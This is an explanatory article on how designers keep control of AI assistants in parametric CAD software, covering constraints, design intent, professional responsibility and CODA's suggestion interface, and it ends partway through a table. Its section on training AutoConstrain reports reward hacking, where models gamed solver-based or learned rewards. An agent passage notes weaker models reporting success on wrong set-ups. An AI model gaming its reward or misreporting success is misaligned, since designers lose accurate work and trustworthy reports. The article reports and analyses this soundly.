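# How users stay in control of AI recommendations in design software

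## What do AI assistants do in design software, and what is there to control?

Engineers, architects and product designers use computer-aided design (CAD) software to draw an object before anyone makes it. Almost every manufactured object or structure starts out as a CAD model, according to *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Since about 2025, CAD software makers have been adding AI assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Some assistants explain how to use the software. Others suggest geometric rules, propose the next command or edit the CAD model when a designer types a request. The designer is still responsible for the finished part, so it matters what an assistant can change and whether the designer can see and stop a change before it happens.

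Most of these tools work in parametric CAD, design software in which dimensions and rules determine a model's shape, so changing one value updates the shape. A change to such a model can look right and still be wrong, as a small worked example shows.

### A plate with four holes

Suppose a designer is modelling a steel plate 120 mm wide, 80 mm deep and 6 mm thick, with an 8 mm bolt hole near each corner. The designer begins with a sketch, a flat drawing of lines, arcs and points that the software uses to make solid geometry. This sketch has a rectangle and four circles. The designer draws them by hand, so the corners are not quite square and the circles differ slightly in size.

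A constraint is a rule the software enforces on geometry, such as keeping two edges parallel or two holes the same size. A dimension is a number attached to the drawing, such as a width of 120 mm. Many of the examples here come from Fusion, Autodesk's CAD program. Autodesk tells beginners that constraints determine how a sketch behaves and dimensions determine how big it is.

How many rules does the plate need? Each of the rectangle's four corners has two coordinates. Each circle has two coordinates for its centre and one value for its radius. That makes 8 + 12 = 20 quantities, or degrees of freedom, for the constraint solver to settle (the solver is the part of the program that works out where everything goes). The designer can use them up as follows:

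- two horizontal and two vertical constraints on the edges remove 4;
- pinning the lower left corner to the origin removes 2;
- the width and the height remove 2;
- three "equal" constraints and one diameter remove 4, so that all the holes share a size;
- eight distances, two for each hole, remove the last 8.

The sketch is now fully constrained. Removing a rule would leave it under-constrained, so part of it could still slide. It would be over-constrained if we added a rule, though a solution might still exist. If the holes sit 15 mm in from the left and right edges, adding a 90 mm dimension between them repeats what the other rules imply, so the sketch can still be solved. A 100 mm dimension would contradict those rules and leave no solution.

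Next the designer extrudes the sketch, pulling the flat outline 6 mm upwards into a solid, and perhaps rounds the four upright edges with an operation called a fillet. Fusion stores each operation as a feature and displays the ordered list of operations, called the model's feature history, as a timeline. According to Autodesk's *Modeling modes in Fusion*, when a parameter changes, the program recomputes the timeline and updates every feature that refers to that parameter.

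The designer changes the width from 120 mm to 160 mm. The outline stretches and the solid stretches with it, while the rounded edges stay on the corners and the holes stay 8 mm across. The new position of the right-hand holes depends on how the designer placed them, which nobody could have told by looking at the plate when it was 120 mm wide.

| How the sketch places the right-hand holes | Distance to right edge, plate 120 mm wide | Plate 160 mm wide | Plate 100 mm wide |
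|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mm from the right edge | 15 mm | 15 mm | 15 mm |
| One eighth of the width from the right edge | 15 mm | 20 mm | 12.5 mm |
| 105 mm from the left edge | 15 mm | 55 mm | off the plate |

All three sketches are fully constrained, and the solver reports no errors for any of them at 160 mm, even though one leaves the holes bunched towards the left. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the plate bolts to. If the machine underneath has bolts 90 mm apart, only the lopsided version still fits.

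Other failures are easier to spot. If the designer never made the holes equal, enlarging one to 10 mm leaves the other three at 8 mm. Cinemre (2024) writes in *Autodesk Fusion Constraints* that when a dimension changes, a constrained sketch adjusts uniformly, while an unconstrained one may move in ways the designer did not expect. Failures can also appear later in the timeline. If someone deletes an edge of the rectangle and redraws it, the fillet may still refer to the deleted edge.

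Designers call the missing information design intent, meaning the relationships they want preserved when the model changes. Much of it lies in the choice between rules that produce the same shape today. Company, Naya and colleagues (2020) give the example of a right angle in *On the Role of Geometric Constraints to Support Design Intent Communication*. A perpendicularity constraint shows the next person that the corner should stay square, while a 90-degree dimension looks like a value that could change. They also point out that automatic constraint detectors tend to tie geometry to the coordinate system rather than to other geometry, which can leave a sketch valid but inflexible. *ReliCAD* (2026) extends design intent beyond the sketch to the dependencies between features and the order in which the designer built them.

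### Four kinds of help

For the purpose of control, the useful way to sort AI assistants is by what each can change.

An assistant that only answers questions does not change the design. The designer asks, for example, how to repeat a hole along an edge, then reads the steps and carries them out. Aura, in the CAD program SOLIDWORKS, is one such tool. In *AI Agents Get Personal*, Wong (2026) judged in February that many assistants in design software were still search engines and databases with natural language added. A wrong answer can waste an afternoon, but the designer still performs every operation.

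Other tools, such as command prediction in Siemens's Designcenter NX, recommend a next step. A recommendation is a change or choice the assistant has proposed but not yet carried out. After the designer extrudes a plate, for example, the program might offer the fillet command. The plate doesn't change until the designer clicks the command.

A tool can also complete a bounded task, such as supplying all the missing rules for the plate's sketch, as Autodesk's *AutoConstrain* does. The result is an AI edit, meaning a change to the model or its data that the assistant carries out. Even this narrow task involves more than it appears to, as the table above shows. *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling* (2026) describes a research system that adds constraints in a fixed order, starting with relations to the surrounding geometry, then relations within the sketch, and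 finally dimensions. The solver of FreeCAD, an open-source CAD program, tests each candidate, and the system discards any that would over-constrain the sketch. This is a sensible consistency check, but it would pass all three versions of the plate. Casey and colleagues, who trained a model on feedback from Fusion's solver, therefore treat a fully constrained sketch as a prerequisite for preserving intent, not as proof of it.

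Finally, an assistant may work as an agent, an AI system that carries out a series of steps with software tools to reach a stated goal. The designer might ask it to widen the plate, keep the bolt spacing and add material until the plate bears a given load. Autodesk Assistant in Fusion can work this way, according to DEVELOP3D's *Autodesk announces updates to AI expansion*. *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026) describes a research prototype that reworked a magnesium stent, a small tube that holds an artery open, by adjusting about 1650 values in its CAD model. With a budget of fifteen simulations and US$19 of language-model calls, the agent lowered the targeted strain measure by a third. A person still had to write the simulation set-up, because weaker models accepted wrong set-ups and reported success. Approving 1650 values one at a time is impractical, so a person can probably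 intervene more usefully by reviewing the goal, the set-up and the finished part.

A product's name doesn't reliably indicate which kind of help it gives. Autodesk describes its Assistant in Fusion as both a source of guidance, with links to help pages and forums, and a tool that can act on the user's behalf. The same chat box may answer one request without changing the user's model, then edit the model in response to the next.

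Software that suggests a designer's next step is much older than language models. In the first half of the 1990s, the research systems Briar and Rockit inferred constraints from the way a user dragged shapes, and let the user pick among several candidates. In 2001 Igarashi and Hughes, in *A Suggestive Interface for 3D Drawing*, suggested whole operations instead of single rules. Their prototype, Chateau, showed possible next steps as small pictures. Some commercial programs then automated the choice. AutoCAD's auto-constraint command and BricsCAD's Auto Parameterize, for example, add rules to a model automatically. In 2021 Veuskens, Heller and Ramakers, in *CODA*, objected that there are always several valid ways to constrain a model. The cable hole in a phone holder might sit at a fixed distance from the top or at a fixed proportion of the height, and only the designer knows which. Their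 own tool therefore went back to offering suggestions. Language models arrived in mainstream products soon afterwards. Onshape, a cloud-based CAD program, introduced its question-answering AI Advisor in April 2025. By 2026 Autodesk was letting outside models such as Anthropic's Claude create and modify geometry inside Fusion. In August Grabowski (2026), in *AI is my CAD Co-Pilot*, surveyed the industry's many assistants, co-pilots and text-to-geometry generators. In November Wong (2026), in *Is Text-to-Code a Precursor to Text-to-CAD?*, discussed prompts that produce modelling code as groundwork for the next phase of automation.

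### What a user may want to know

Suppose an assistant offers to add a rule that keeps the plate's four holes equal, and all four already measure 8 mm. Accepting the rule changes nothing on the screen until somebody edits a diameter. A preview, which shows what a change would do before the software applies it, therefore has to show how the plate would respond to a later edit. CODA animates the model because a picture of its current shape can't show this.

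The assistant's reason for proposing this change is separate from the change itself, and may concern either the plate or the assistant. If the reason is "The four circles have the same diameter", the designer can check it by measuring. "Holes arranged like this were usually equal in the training data" may be true, and may even be what produced the recommendation, but the designer cannot check it from inside the CAD program, and it has no bearing on whether these particular holes should stay equal.

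The designer may also want to know how the existing geometry came about, especially in a model that a colleague or an assistant built. The geometry's provenance is the record of which operations, inputs and authors produced it, and Fusion's timeline shows part of that record. With the controls that Autodesk's *Parametric Timeline and Features in Fusion* describes, the designer can step through the plate's construction one feature at a time, or suppress a feature and see which later ones disappear with it. But the timeline lists operations, while the rules that place the holes are inside the sketch, where Company and colleagues note that a reader of the feature list cannot see them. The designer has to open the sketch to find out which row of the table applies.

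Some models have no feature history. In direct modelling, the designer pushes and pulls faces, and Autodesk warns that users cannot later convert the resulting geometry into individual parametric features. Zou and Liu (2025), in *Semantic Direct Modeling*, built a system that turns a spoken instruction, such as moving a slot 3 mm forward, into direct-modelling commands in Siemens NX. They acknowledge that direct edits in general can break parametric relationships. A designer could get exactly the shape requested but have no way to find out how it was made.

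### Explanation and authority

Good answers to these questions make a tool more intelligible, meaning users can understand what it is doing and why. User authority is the user's effective power to decide which AI edits take effect and remain. A tool can provide intelligibility or user authority without the other.

An ordinary constraint solver can explain a limit that the user has no power to refuse. Suppose a designer fixes two sides of a triangle at 30 mm and 40 mm, then enters 100 mm for the base. No such triangle exists. Cimatron's *Constraining over constraining the sketch* describes how the CAD program turns the affected geometry red and underlines the offending dimension. The user can then delete a dimension, modify one or demote one to a reference dimension, which reports a length without controlling it. The explanation is clear, but the user still can't keep all three lengths in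 force. That limit is reasonable because it comes from geometry. An assistant that resized a plate's holes, logged every step and offered no way to undo the changes would leave the designer just as unable to refuse, with much less justification.

In Chateau, by contrast, the user draws lines in a three-dimensional scene and highlights some of them as hints. Twenty small programs, which Igarashi and Hughes call suggestion engines, each respond to one pattern in the highlighted lines. Two connected perpendicular lines bring up a rectangle, and three bring up a box. The results appear as thumbnails. The user can sweep the cursor across them to see each result at full size, click one to accept it, or ignore them all and go on drawing. Refusing a suggestion only means more work, since the user can always make the box by hand from twelve lines and six faces.

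Chateau never gives reasons for its suggestions. The thumbnails appear in the order in which the programmers wrote the engines, so their order doesn't reflect merit. The engines also require exact matches, and when the hints fit no pattern, the system suggests nothing. Igarashi and Hughes list this as a drawback because the user cannot tell why nothing has happened.

The user tests were informal. Computer science graduate students learned the system in about half an hour and were generally satisfied. When six students from a graphics class rated the engines, all six approved of the one that completes rectangles. None approved of the one that extends lines until they meet a surface above, and five disliked it. The sample is too small to prove much about suggestive interfaces in general, but the class asked for a way to switch each feature on and off, even though they could already ignore any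 suggestion.

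## Why should the designer have the last word?

Giving the designer the final decision takes time, and designers make mistakes too. Its defenders give three reasons for doing it anyway. First, a part's shape doesn't determine how the part should behave when somebody changes it. Second, users who distrust an automatic tool check its work, which uses up the time it saved. Third, somebody has to be responsible for the finished design. The first reason has the best evidence, while the second relies mostly on one company's account.

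### What the shape leaves open

The phone holder that Veuskens and colleagues describe shows how much the choice of rule matters. The designer can place its centred cable hole by a fixed distance or by a ratio of the height, measured from either end. Suppose the holder is 120 mm tall and the hole is 20 mm tall, which leaves 50 mm above and below the hole. The table shows where each rule puts the hole at other heights, and adds a fifth rule that keeps the two gaps equal.

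| Rule for the hole | Gap above the hole, for a holder *h* mm tall | Gaps above and below at 180 mm | Gaps above and below at 60 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed distance from the top | 50 | 50 and 110 | hole runs off the bottom |
| Fixed distance from the bottom | *h* − 70 | 110 and 50 | hole runs off the top |
| Fixed ratio from the top | 5*h*/12 | 75 and 85 | 25 and 15 |
| Fixed ratio from the bottom | 7*h*/12 − 20 | 85 and 75 | 15 and 25 |
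| Equal gaps | (*h* − 20)/2 | 80 and 80 | 20 and 20 |

All five formulas give 50 when *h* is 120. The drawing supplies that one value, and the rule has to supply all the others. (The two ratio rules differ slightly because they measure to the nearest edge of the hole, which stays 20 mm tall. If they measured to its centre, both ratios would be one half and the hole would stay in the middle.)

The right rule depends on why the designer is making the holder taller. If the holder needs to fit a bigger phone with its charging port halfway up, the hole should stay centred. If the phone is the same and the extra height is for a label above it, the hole should keep its distance from the bottom. In both cases the designer types 180 into the same box, so even an assistant that had the geometry and the exact edit in advance couldn't pick the right rule without the reason for the edit.

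Real sketches leave many such questions open. Veuskens and colleagues redrew twenty sketches for a desk, a bookshelf and a chair in Fusion, which adds basic constraints automatically while the user draws. CODA then searched each finished drawing for relationships that no constraint enforced, such as two edges of the same length. After grouping related ones, it found between 9 and 401 per sketch. Some of these are surely accidental. A program can measure that two lengths are equal, but the measurement doesn't show whether the designer meant them to be.

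Nobody can deduce intent from shape alone, as the phone holder shows, but software may still guess it correctly. Four equal holes in the corners of a plate are probably meant to stay equal, and software trained on enough sketches could learn that. Research on Autodesk's AutoConstrain partly answers how often software can guess intent.

### Training a model with a solver

AutoConstrain came out in January 2025, according to Autodesk Research's *Using AI to Power AutoConstrain in Fusion Automated Sketching*. That October, *AI Alignment in CAD Design* (Willis, Casey and Zhang, 2025) described an attempt to bring such rules closer to design intent. The study tested experimental models, so its percentages are not failure rates for the released feature.

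The researchers started with Vitruvion, a model that takes the points, lines and curves of a sketch and produces a list of constraints and dimensions. They trained it on 2.8 million sketches that people had made in Onshape, and it reproduced those people's habits. Only 8.27% of the training sketches were fully constrained, and the base model fully constrained 8.9% of the test sketches. Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on good examples only, raised the figure to 34%.

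The next stage used Fusion's constraint solver as an automatic examiner. Casey and colleagues give the details of the method that scored highest:

1. The model produces eight candidate lists of rules for a sketch.
2. The solver applies each list to the geometry, usually in 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.
3. A formula turns the outcome into a score, called the reward. It adds the share of curves and the share of points that are fully constrained, then subtracts 0.25 if the geometry has shifted noticeably. A list that over-constrains the sketch, or that has no solution, scores −1.
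4. Training makes the lists with above-average scores more likely in future and the others less likely.

This method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each list's score with the average score of the other seven. If one list scores 2, the maximum, and the others score 1 each, training pushes the best list up with a weight of 2 − 1 = 1. It pushes each of the others down with a weight of about 0.14, because the other seven lists average 8/7. The attraction of using a solver is that it can score millions of lists this way, which no panel of designers could do.

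| Training method | Fully constrained | Stable | Distinct results in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.9% | 92% | 65% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 34% | 92% | 47% |
| Direct Preference Optimization (learns from pairs of better and worse lists) | 65% | 88% | 53% |
| Expert Iteration (retrains on its own lists that pass the solver's tests) | 72% | 86% | 63% |
| RLOO | 93% | 89% | 32% |

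A result counts as stable if applying the rules leaves the geometry roughly where the designer drew it. The test is coarse because it divides the sketch plane into only four cells along each axis and checks whether anything has moved to a different cell. Casey and colleagues found visibly distorted sketches that passed it. The 93% also includes sketches that failed the stability test. About 84% of RLOO's results passed every test.

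### The model that added dimensions

Casey and colleagues found that models trained with RLOO and closely related methods produced far more dimensions than constraints. They explain that the scoring formula encouraged this because adding a dimension removes a degree of freedom with no risk of the penalty for shifted geometry. The model chooses where a dimension goes, but the solver takes its value from the drawing, so a new dimension records an existing length and can't distort anything.

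On the plate with four holes, a list like this might give each hole its own 8 mm diameter instead of one diameter and three "equal" constraints. The sketch would be stable and fully constrained, but changing the size of one hole would not change the others. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking, when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. The team added a penalty based on the ratio of constraints to dimensions. This removed the excess dimensions, but fewer sketches were then stable and fully constrained.

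The team asked five professional CAD designers to compare five versions of the model on 30 sketches. For each sketch, each designer saw all ten possible pairs of versions and had to choose one from each pair, which gave 1,500 judgments. They preferred Expert Iteration to supervised fine-tuning 83.33% of the time. Taken together, Expert Iteration, Direct Preference Optimization and RLOO with the penalty beat supervised fine-tuning 74.22% of the time.

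Casey and colleagues report that those same three methods consistently beat RLOO without the penalty, the version that scored 93%. So the designers preferred a model that fully constrained 72% of sketches to one that fully constrained 93%. Willis and colleagues report the 93% and the designers' strong preference in one sentence of their summary, although the two results come from different models.

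The comparison has limits. The designers saw images of other people's sketches and did not edit them, so they were judging whether a set of rules looked sensible. Nobody asked the people who drew the sketches what they had wanted. The designers compared the models only with one another, not with rules written by a person. Still, five professionals were enough to expose a fault that the solver's score had rewarded.

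### What a solver can check

A solver can check whether anything in a sketch can still move, whether the rules contradict one another, and whether applying them shifts the geometry. It can also calculate where each rule would put the hole if the phone holder's height changed. But it has no information about the phone. As with the three versions of the plate, it would accept every rule in the table at 180 mm, and at 60 mm it could place the hole beyond the end of the holder without finding a contradiction.

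It also covers only part of the CAD model, since a sketch solver tests neither the feature dependencies nor the building order that *ReliCAD* includes in design intent. The Autodesk experiments were narrower still, covering only sketches with at most 16 geometric elements. They left out symmetry constraints to simplify training, though Willis and colleagues give symmetry as an example of design intent. An AI model can sometimes get the same effect in other ways, such as with a midpoint constraint.

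Casey and colleagues suggest that future training should include designers' own preferences. One of their failed experiments shows why that may be hard. They trained a second model to predict the solver's results and used its predictions as the reward. The predicted scores kept rising while the true share of fully constrained curves fell, because the first model had learned to produce lists of rules that the second misjudged. The team could detect this by checking the predictions against the real solver. If the second model predicted design intent instead, only the designers could check its predictions.

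Autodesk's *AI in Manufacturing* claims that AutoConstrain preserves the designer's intent throughout a project, which is more than the study supports. The feature's controls also suggest that its results may not always match that intent. Autodesk's *Automatically constrain and dimension your sketch* explains that the user can generate several results, delete unwanted constraints and select the result that suits. That is a sensible response to the phone-holder problem, provided the results differ. In the experiments, training with the solver made them more alike. The proportion of distinct results fell from 65% for the base model to 32% for RLOO, and giving RLOO eight attempts instead of one raised its success rate by less than two percentage points. A designer who kept asking that model for alternatives would often get the same answer. Expert Iteration, which the designers liked best, kept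 nearly all of the base model's variety.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Bricsys, the company behind BricsCAD, says it tried full automation and had to back away from it. Its head of research and development, Wouter Nys, told the Belgian newspaper De Tijd that users were spending about 80% of their time on work that made up 20% of a project's value, mostly repetitive actions and small adjustments. The company experimented with AI tools that did parts of this work without the user. Bricsys says people didn't use the tools enough. They didn't trust the results, so they checked and corrected them by hand and saved no time.

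For example, suppose constraining a sketch by hand takes 10 minutes. With the automatic tool, the designer spends 6 minutes checking the result, and one result in four needs a 12-minute repair. The average time is 6 + 3 = 9 minutes, so the tool saves one minute. If checking takes 8 minutes, the tool adds one minute. A more accurate tool would reduce repairs, but it wouldn't reduce checking time as long as users felt they had to check everything.

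Bricsys has not published figures that would show whether its users were in this position, and its account doesn't give the number of users, the tasks or the minutes spent. The nearest thing to independent support comes from Tom Veuskens, but he now does his research at and for Bricsys. He built CODA and ran experiments with a prototype during his doctorate at Hasselt University, and he told Bricsys that constant checking and adjustment often cancelled the time saved by a fully automated system. The paper on CODA contains no user study. The abstract of his 2024 thesis, *Advancing Design Reuse through Intelligible Dialogs in Feature-Based CAD Modeling*, mentions an evaluation but gives no times or error rates, and the university's repository keeps the full thesis closed until September 2029.

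Bricsys also has an interest in the conclusion, because it is developing what it calls guided automation, in which the software offers choices and explains their effects while the user decides. But companies don't usually volunteer that customers ignored their tools, which makes the basic story easier to believe. Some users of some automatic tools probably saved nothing, though whether that is typical is unknown.

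Offering suggestions doesn't remove the need for checking either. Hestus, which makes the Fusion add-in Sketch Helper, reports that when the tool offered several constraints, users had to assess each one to find the best. The company responded by ranking the suggestions and predicting the user's next action. Ranking saves effort, but it also lets the software make part of the choice again, since a busy designer may well take the first suggestion. The complaint from Bricsys's users is therefore a good reason to make results quick to check. It is a weaker reason to insist that a person make every choice, because a fully automatic tool with a fast, trustworthy check would resolve it just as well.

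### Who answers for the design

For some work, it is already settled who has authority. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals a set of plans takes professional responsibility for them. The Board of Ethical Review at the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) issues opinions on such duties, and NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies those duties to AI-assisted drafting.

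In the case, an environmental engineer called Engineer A has to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and draw up plans for changes to the groundwater infrastructure at the same site. The mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts has retired. Engineer A uses AI software for both jobs, checks the report thoroughly against professional journals, and gives the plans only a cursory review. The client then finds misaligned dimensions in the plans, which also lack safety features that local regulations require.

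The board found Engineer A's conduct unethical because the engineer had failed to keep "responsible charge" of the AI tool and its output before sealing the plans, not because the engineer had used AI for drafting. NSPE defines responsible charge as active engagement in the work from conception to completion, with the engineer personally making the engineering decisions or supervising the people who make them. Reviewing documents that someone else prepared, without involvement in the design, does not qualify.

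Responsible charge, as NSPE defines it, requires more than having the last word. If an assistant designs a whole bracket while the engineer is at lunch and then displays an "approve" button, the engineer is completely free to refuse the design. But clicking the button would not amount to responsible charge, however carefully the engineer looked at the design first. The board compares AI to an engineering intern and says the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. It also says AI-generated technical work needs at least as much scrutiny as work by people.

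The opinion is less clear about which details this covers. Whether a plate's holes follow its edge or the bolts underneath is plainly an engineering decision, but the order in which the software rounds the corners and cuts the holes often isn't. An agent may make hundreds of choices of both kinds, and the board doesn't say how an engineer should separate them.

The board's older opinions show that the principle predates language models. In Case 90-6, almost 35 years earlier, the board allowed engineers to seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design systems, by themselves or by others under their direction and control. It also warned that such software could become a crutch or a substitute for judgment. Case 98-3 involved a CD-ROM advertised as letting someone who had never designed a highway do so by pointing and clicking. An engineer with no experience in the field bought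 it and began offering design services, which the board found unethical. In the AI case, Engineer A was competent, so the problem was supervision.

The board's position on disclosure is unclear. It says in its discussion that the AI's contribution to the report and plans warranted disclosure to the client, but it concludes that engineers have no professional or ethical obligation to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, though they should consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. The board is firmer on confidentiality, saying that uploading the client's information to an open AI service without permission amounted to making it public.

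Architects so far have less guidance on using AI than surveyors, who already have binding rules. In July, Specification Online's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reported that the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA) planned to develop a policy on responsible AI use during 2026, along with an AI supplement to its Plan of Work. The RIBA's Canadian counterpart, RAIC, has committed to developing guidance on judgment, disclosure, authorship and risk. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has required members and regulated firms to follow its standard on responsible AI use since 9 March 2026, according to Ward's *New standard provides guidance on emerging technologies* (2026).

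Where these duties apply, they are a strong reason to give users authority. It would be unfair to hold an engineer responsible for a change that the software made without consent and that the engineer couldn't reverse. But not everyone who uses CAD has these duties. For example, nobody seals the drawings for most phone holders. Being responsible for a design also doesn't mean that someone is a good judge of it.

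### If the tool is better than the reviewer

If a tool becomes more reliable than the person checking it, that person will still catch some of its errors but will also overrule it when it is right. Which effect is larger depends on how often the tool is wrong.

Take a reviewer who catches 60% of wrong recommendations and spoils 5% of correct ones. If the tool makes 1,000 recommendations and gets 100 wrong, the reviewer fixes 60 and spoils 45. The number of errors falls from 100 to 85. If the tool gets only 20 wrong, the same reviewer fixes 12 and spoils 49, and the errors rise from 20 to 57. In general, review reduces errors only when

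*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

where *e* is the tool's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches and *s* is the share of correct recommendations the reviewer spoils. As *e* shrinks, the left side shrinks with it, while the right side hardly changes.

The numbers are invented, but there are reasons to worry about real reviewers. Veuskens and colleagues cite one study in which engineering students struggled to tell whether a profile was over- or under-constrained, and another in which trained modellers under time pressure produced models that were hard to modify. The sketches in Autodesk's training set had a median of five constraints and no dimensions, so designers who are free to record their intent often don't. Some of those sketches may never have been meant for editing. Even so, without an automatic rule there will often be no rule, and a reasonable guess may be better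 than that. In the NSPE case, Engineer A also missed mistakes when reviewing the plans, and the client found them.

One reply is that the inequality applies only if a recommendation is right or wrong before anyone reviews it. That condition holds for a contradictory dimension or a missing safety feature, but not always for the phone holder. If the designer hasn't yet decided whether a taller version is for a bigger phone or for a label, the tool can't be more reliable about the correct answer, because there isn't one until the designer chooses.

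This reply applies to fewer cases than it first appears to, because the designer has often already made the decision and left evidence of it in the project. An assistant that could read the whole assembly might notice that the machine under the plate has bolts 90 mm apart and keep the holes at that spacing, even if a tired designer had overlooked it. A part's shape alone doesn't establish what the designer intended, but considering it with the neighbouring parts, the written requirements and the designer's earlier models leaves far fewer possibilities. An assistant that can use more of this evidence needs to ask fewer questions.

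A better reply separates authority from inspection. The inequality counts against making a person examine every recommendation, but the designer can still have the power to refuse one, limit the tool beforehand or reverse a change a week later when the label turns out to matter. They may seldom need to use that power. Engineers already treat the constraint solver this way, since they don't rework its equations by hand but can delete any rule they gave it. Responsible charge could develop in the same way, with engineers spending less time on routine output and more on the limits they set, the tests the tool has to pass and the decisions that could hurt someone. NSPE's opinion doesn't endorse this shift, because it calls for the same scrutiny that human work would get, however reliable the tool is.

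Even occasional review needs people who can recognise a bad model, and there may be fewer of them in future. In a RIBA report that the law firm Beale & Co summarises, 61% of respondents thought AI would make it harder for people early in their careers to gain the skills they need, because juniors often learn from the routine tasks that software can take over. This is a survey of opinion about architecture, but if the respondents are right, reviewers will catch fewer errors, and the case against relying on them will get stronger even if the tools stop improving.

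## How can a tool show what a suggestion would do and how a model was built?

Designers who can refuse a suggestion still need to understand it, which is hard to do from a CAD model alone. Accepting a constraint often changes nothing on the screen, and two parts with the same shape can have quite different feature histories. Researchers at Hasselt University in Belgium built two Fusion add-ins that address these problems by animating the model. CODA (2021) shows what a suggested constraint would do, and History in Motion (2023) shows the operations that produced the face the designer has selected. Neither paper reports a user study, so the evidence for both tools is mostly worked examples. The closest thing to a test is a later study of a different Fusion add-in, which had mixed results with eight people.

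### Designing a laptop stand with CODA

Veuskens and colleagues explain CODA through Emily, an imaginary beginner designing a laptop stand to laser-cut from flat sheet. The stand's pieces slot together, so the slots have to match the thickness of the sheet.

1. Emily sketches the stand's side profile and adds dimensions to suit her laptop. The tabs and the slot all measure 5 mm.
2. CODA points out the match and asks whether these sizes should always be the same. When she hovers over the suggestion, the tabs and slot grow and shrink together on her drawing. She accepts, and CODA replaces the fixed 5 mm dimension with dimensions that share one value.
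3. The slot sits in the middle of the bottom edge, but only because its distance from the left happens to put it there. CODA suggests replacing that distance with a rule that keeps the edges on either side of the slot equal. Emily watches the animation and accepts.
4. Two vertical edges on the right line up, but no rule keeps them in line. The animation moves them apart, which shows her that if the slanted edge changed length, the base wouldn't follow. She tells CODA to make the edges collinear, so that they stay on one straight line.
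5. Emily extrudes the profile by 5 mm. CODA detects that this depth equals the size of the tabs and slot, and suggests linking them.

If she later switches from 5 mm sheet to 3 mm, the link from the last step lets her change one number, and the tabs and slot shrink to match. Without the link, the slot would stay at 5 mm and the joints would be loose.

CODA looks for four types of relation. Ground relations tie a line to the coordinate system, for example by making it horizontal. Geometric relations include parallel, tangent and collinear lines. Dimensional relations concern matching sizes and positions. Algebraic relations are formulas, such as one edge being twice as long as another. CODA automatically suggests only the most common ratios (equal, a half, a third and a quarter). For anything else, the designer selects two items and CODA lists the ways to relate their measurements as a ratio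 or a difference. If one edge is 30 mm long and another is 45 mm, the longer edge could be 1.5 times the shorter one or 15 mm longer. If the shorter edge then grows to 60 mm, the longer edge becomes 90 mm with the ratio or 75 mm with the difference.

CODA can only suggest a relation that already holds. It would not suggest making the four holes in the plate equal, because the hand-drawn circles differ slightly in size. Veuskens and colleagues leave such near-matches to future work.

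The same limit causes trouble when a designer tests a model by changing a dimension. If widening the stand spoils its symmetry because a constraint is missing, the relation no longer holds, so CODA can't suggest it. CODA therefore reports how many relations the last operation broke. The designer can undo the operation and pick which relations to enforce from a list of the broken ones. This may suit people who don't know which constraints they need until something goes wrong.

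### When "no" adds the constraint

CODA's animations work in two ways, and the buttons change meaning between them.

| Type of relation | What the animation shows | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground or geometric | Movement that is possible without the constraint | Discards the suggestion | Adds the constraint |
| Dimensional or algebraic | How the parts would behave with the constraint | Adds the constraint | Discards the suggestion |

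CODA shows the two vertical edges drifting apart and asks whether that movement is allowed. Emily wants them to stay in line, so she has to answer "no". CODA also shows the tabs and slot changing size together and asks whether that suits the design, and she answers "yes".

Each question makes sense on its own. Showing the unwanted movement is probably also clearer for geometric relations, because the designer sees little change when two edges stay in line. But the reversal could cause slips, where a person knows what they want but presses the wrong button. This is an inference from the design, as Veuskens and colleagues give no data on errors. Emily accepts two suggestions with "yes" and then needs "no" to accept the third. If she presses "yes" out of habit, the edges stay free to move, and she can't see the mistake because they line up either way.

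Adding a constraint by mistake may do more harm than leaving one out. A designer who wants to clear a long list of suggestions might click "no" repeatedly and add constraints without meaning to. The designer may learn of a missing constraint later from CODA's message about broken relations, but an unwanted constraint breaks no relation, so the designer might not notice it until they try to move an edge and can't. Buttons that named the result, such as "Keep in line" and "Leave free", would remove the ambiguity and keep both kinds of animation.

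The animations also use standard movements, tilting lines by five degrees either way and varying sizes between half and double their current value. These show what sort of rule CODA is proposing, but not whether the stand will fit the next laptop Emily buys. To find out, she would still have to enter that laptop's dimensions and look at the result.

### Keeping the list of suggestions short

CODA compares items in pairs, so the number of suggestions can grow quickly. In an example from Veuskens and colleagues, six edges of the same length produce 30 suggestions. (Six edges make only 15 pairs, so the 30 must include each pair in both directions.) CODA groups them into one suggestion that makes all six edges equal. The designer can open the group and remove an edge that matches only by coincidence.

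CODA also has to leave out relations that other constraints already enforce. Fusion gives add-ins a list of the constraints in a sketch, but not the relations that those constraints imply. If line A is parallel to line B, and B is parallel to line C, A must be parallel to C even though the list contains no such constraint. Suggesting that constraint would waste the designer's time, and adding it would over-constrain the sketch.

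To find these implied relations, CODA translates each constraint into a set of items whose relative distances or angles are fixed. The two parallel constraints become the sets {A, B} and {B, C}. Because both contain B, CODA merges them into {A, B, C}. A and C are now in the same set, so CODA drops the suggestion to make them parallel. CODA uses another 20 rules, taken from earlier research on constraint solving, for more complicated merges of distances and angles.

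Sometimes the designer can't accept a suggestion without removing an existing constraint. Suppose three points lie in a row at 20, 70 and 120 mm from the left edge of a part, each set by its own dimension. Both gaps are 50 mm, so CODA might suggest keeping them equal. The three dimensions already fix the points, so accepting the suggestion means removing one of the dimensions. If the designer removes the middle dimension and later moves the last point to 160 mm, the middle point moves to 90 mm. If the designer removes the first dimension instead, the same edit moves the first point to −20 mm, beyond the edge of the part. When several constraints could be removed, CODA offers separate suggestions and uses the animations to show how they differ.

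These measures make the list much shorter, but it can still be long. Veuskens and colleagues measured its length by running CODA on the twenty furniture sketches, first with no constraints and then with the basic ones that Fusion adds during drawing. The table gives their counts after grouping and the medians calculated from those counts.

| Sketch | Suggestions with no constraints | Suggestions with Fusion's default constraints |
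|---|---|---|
| Smallest (32 items) | 12 | 9 |
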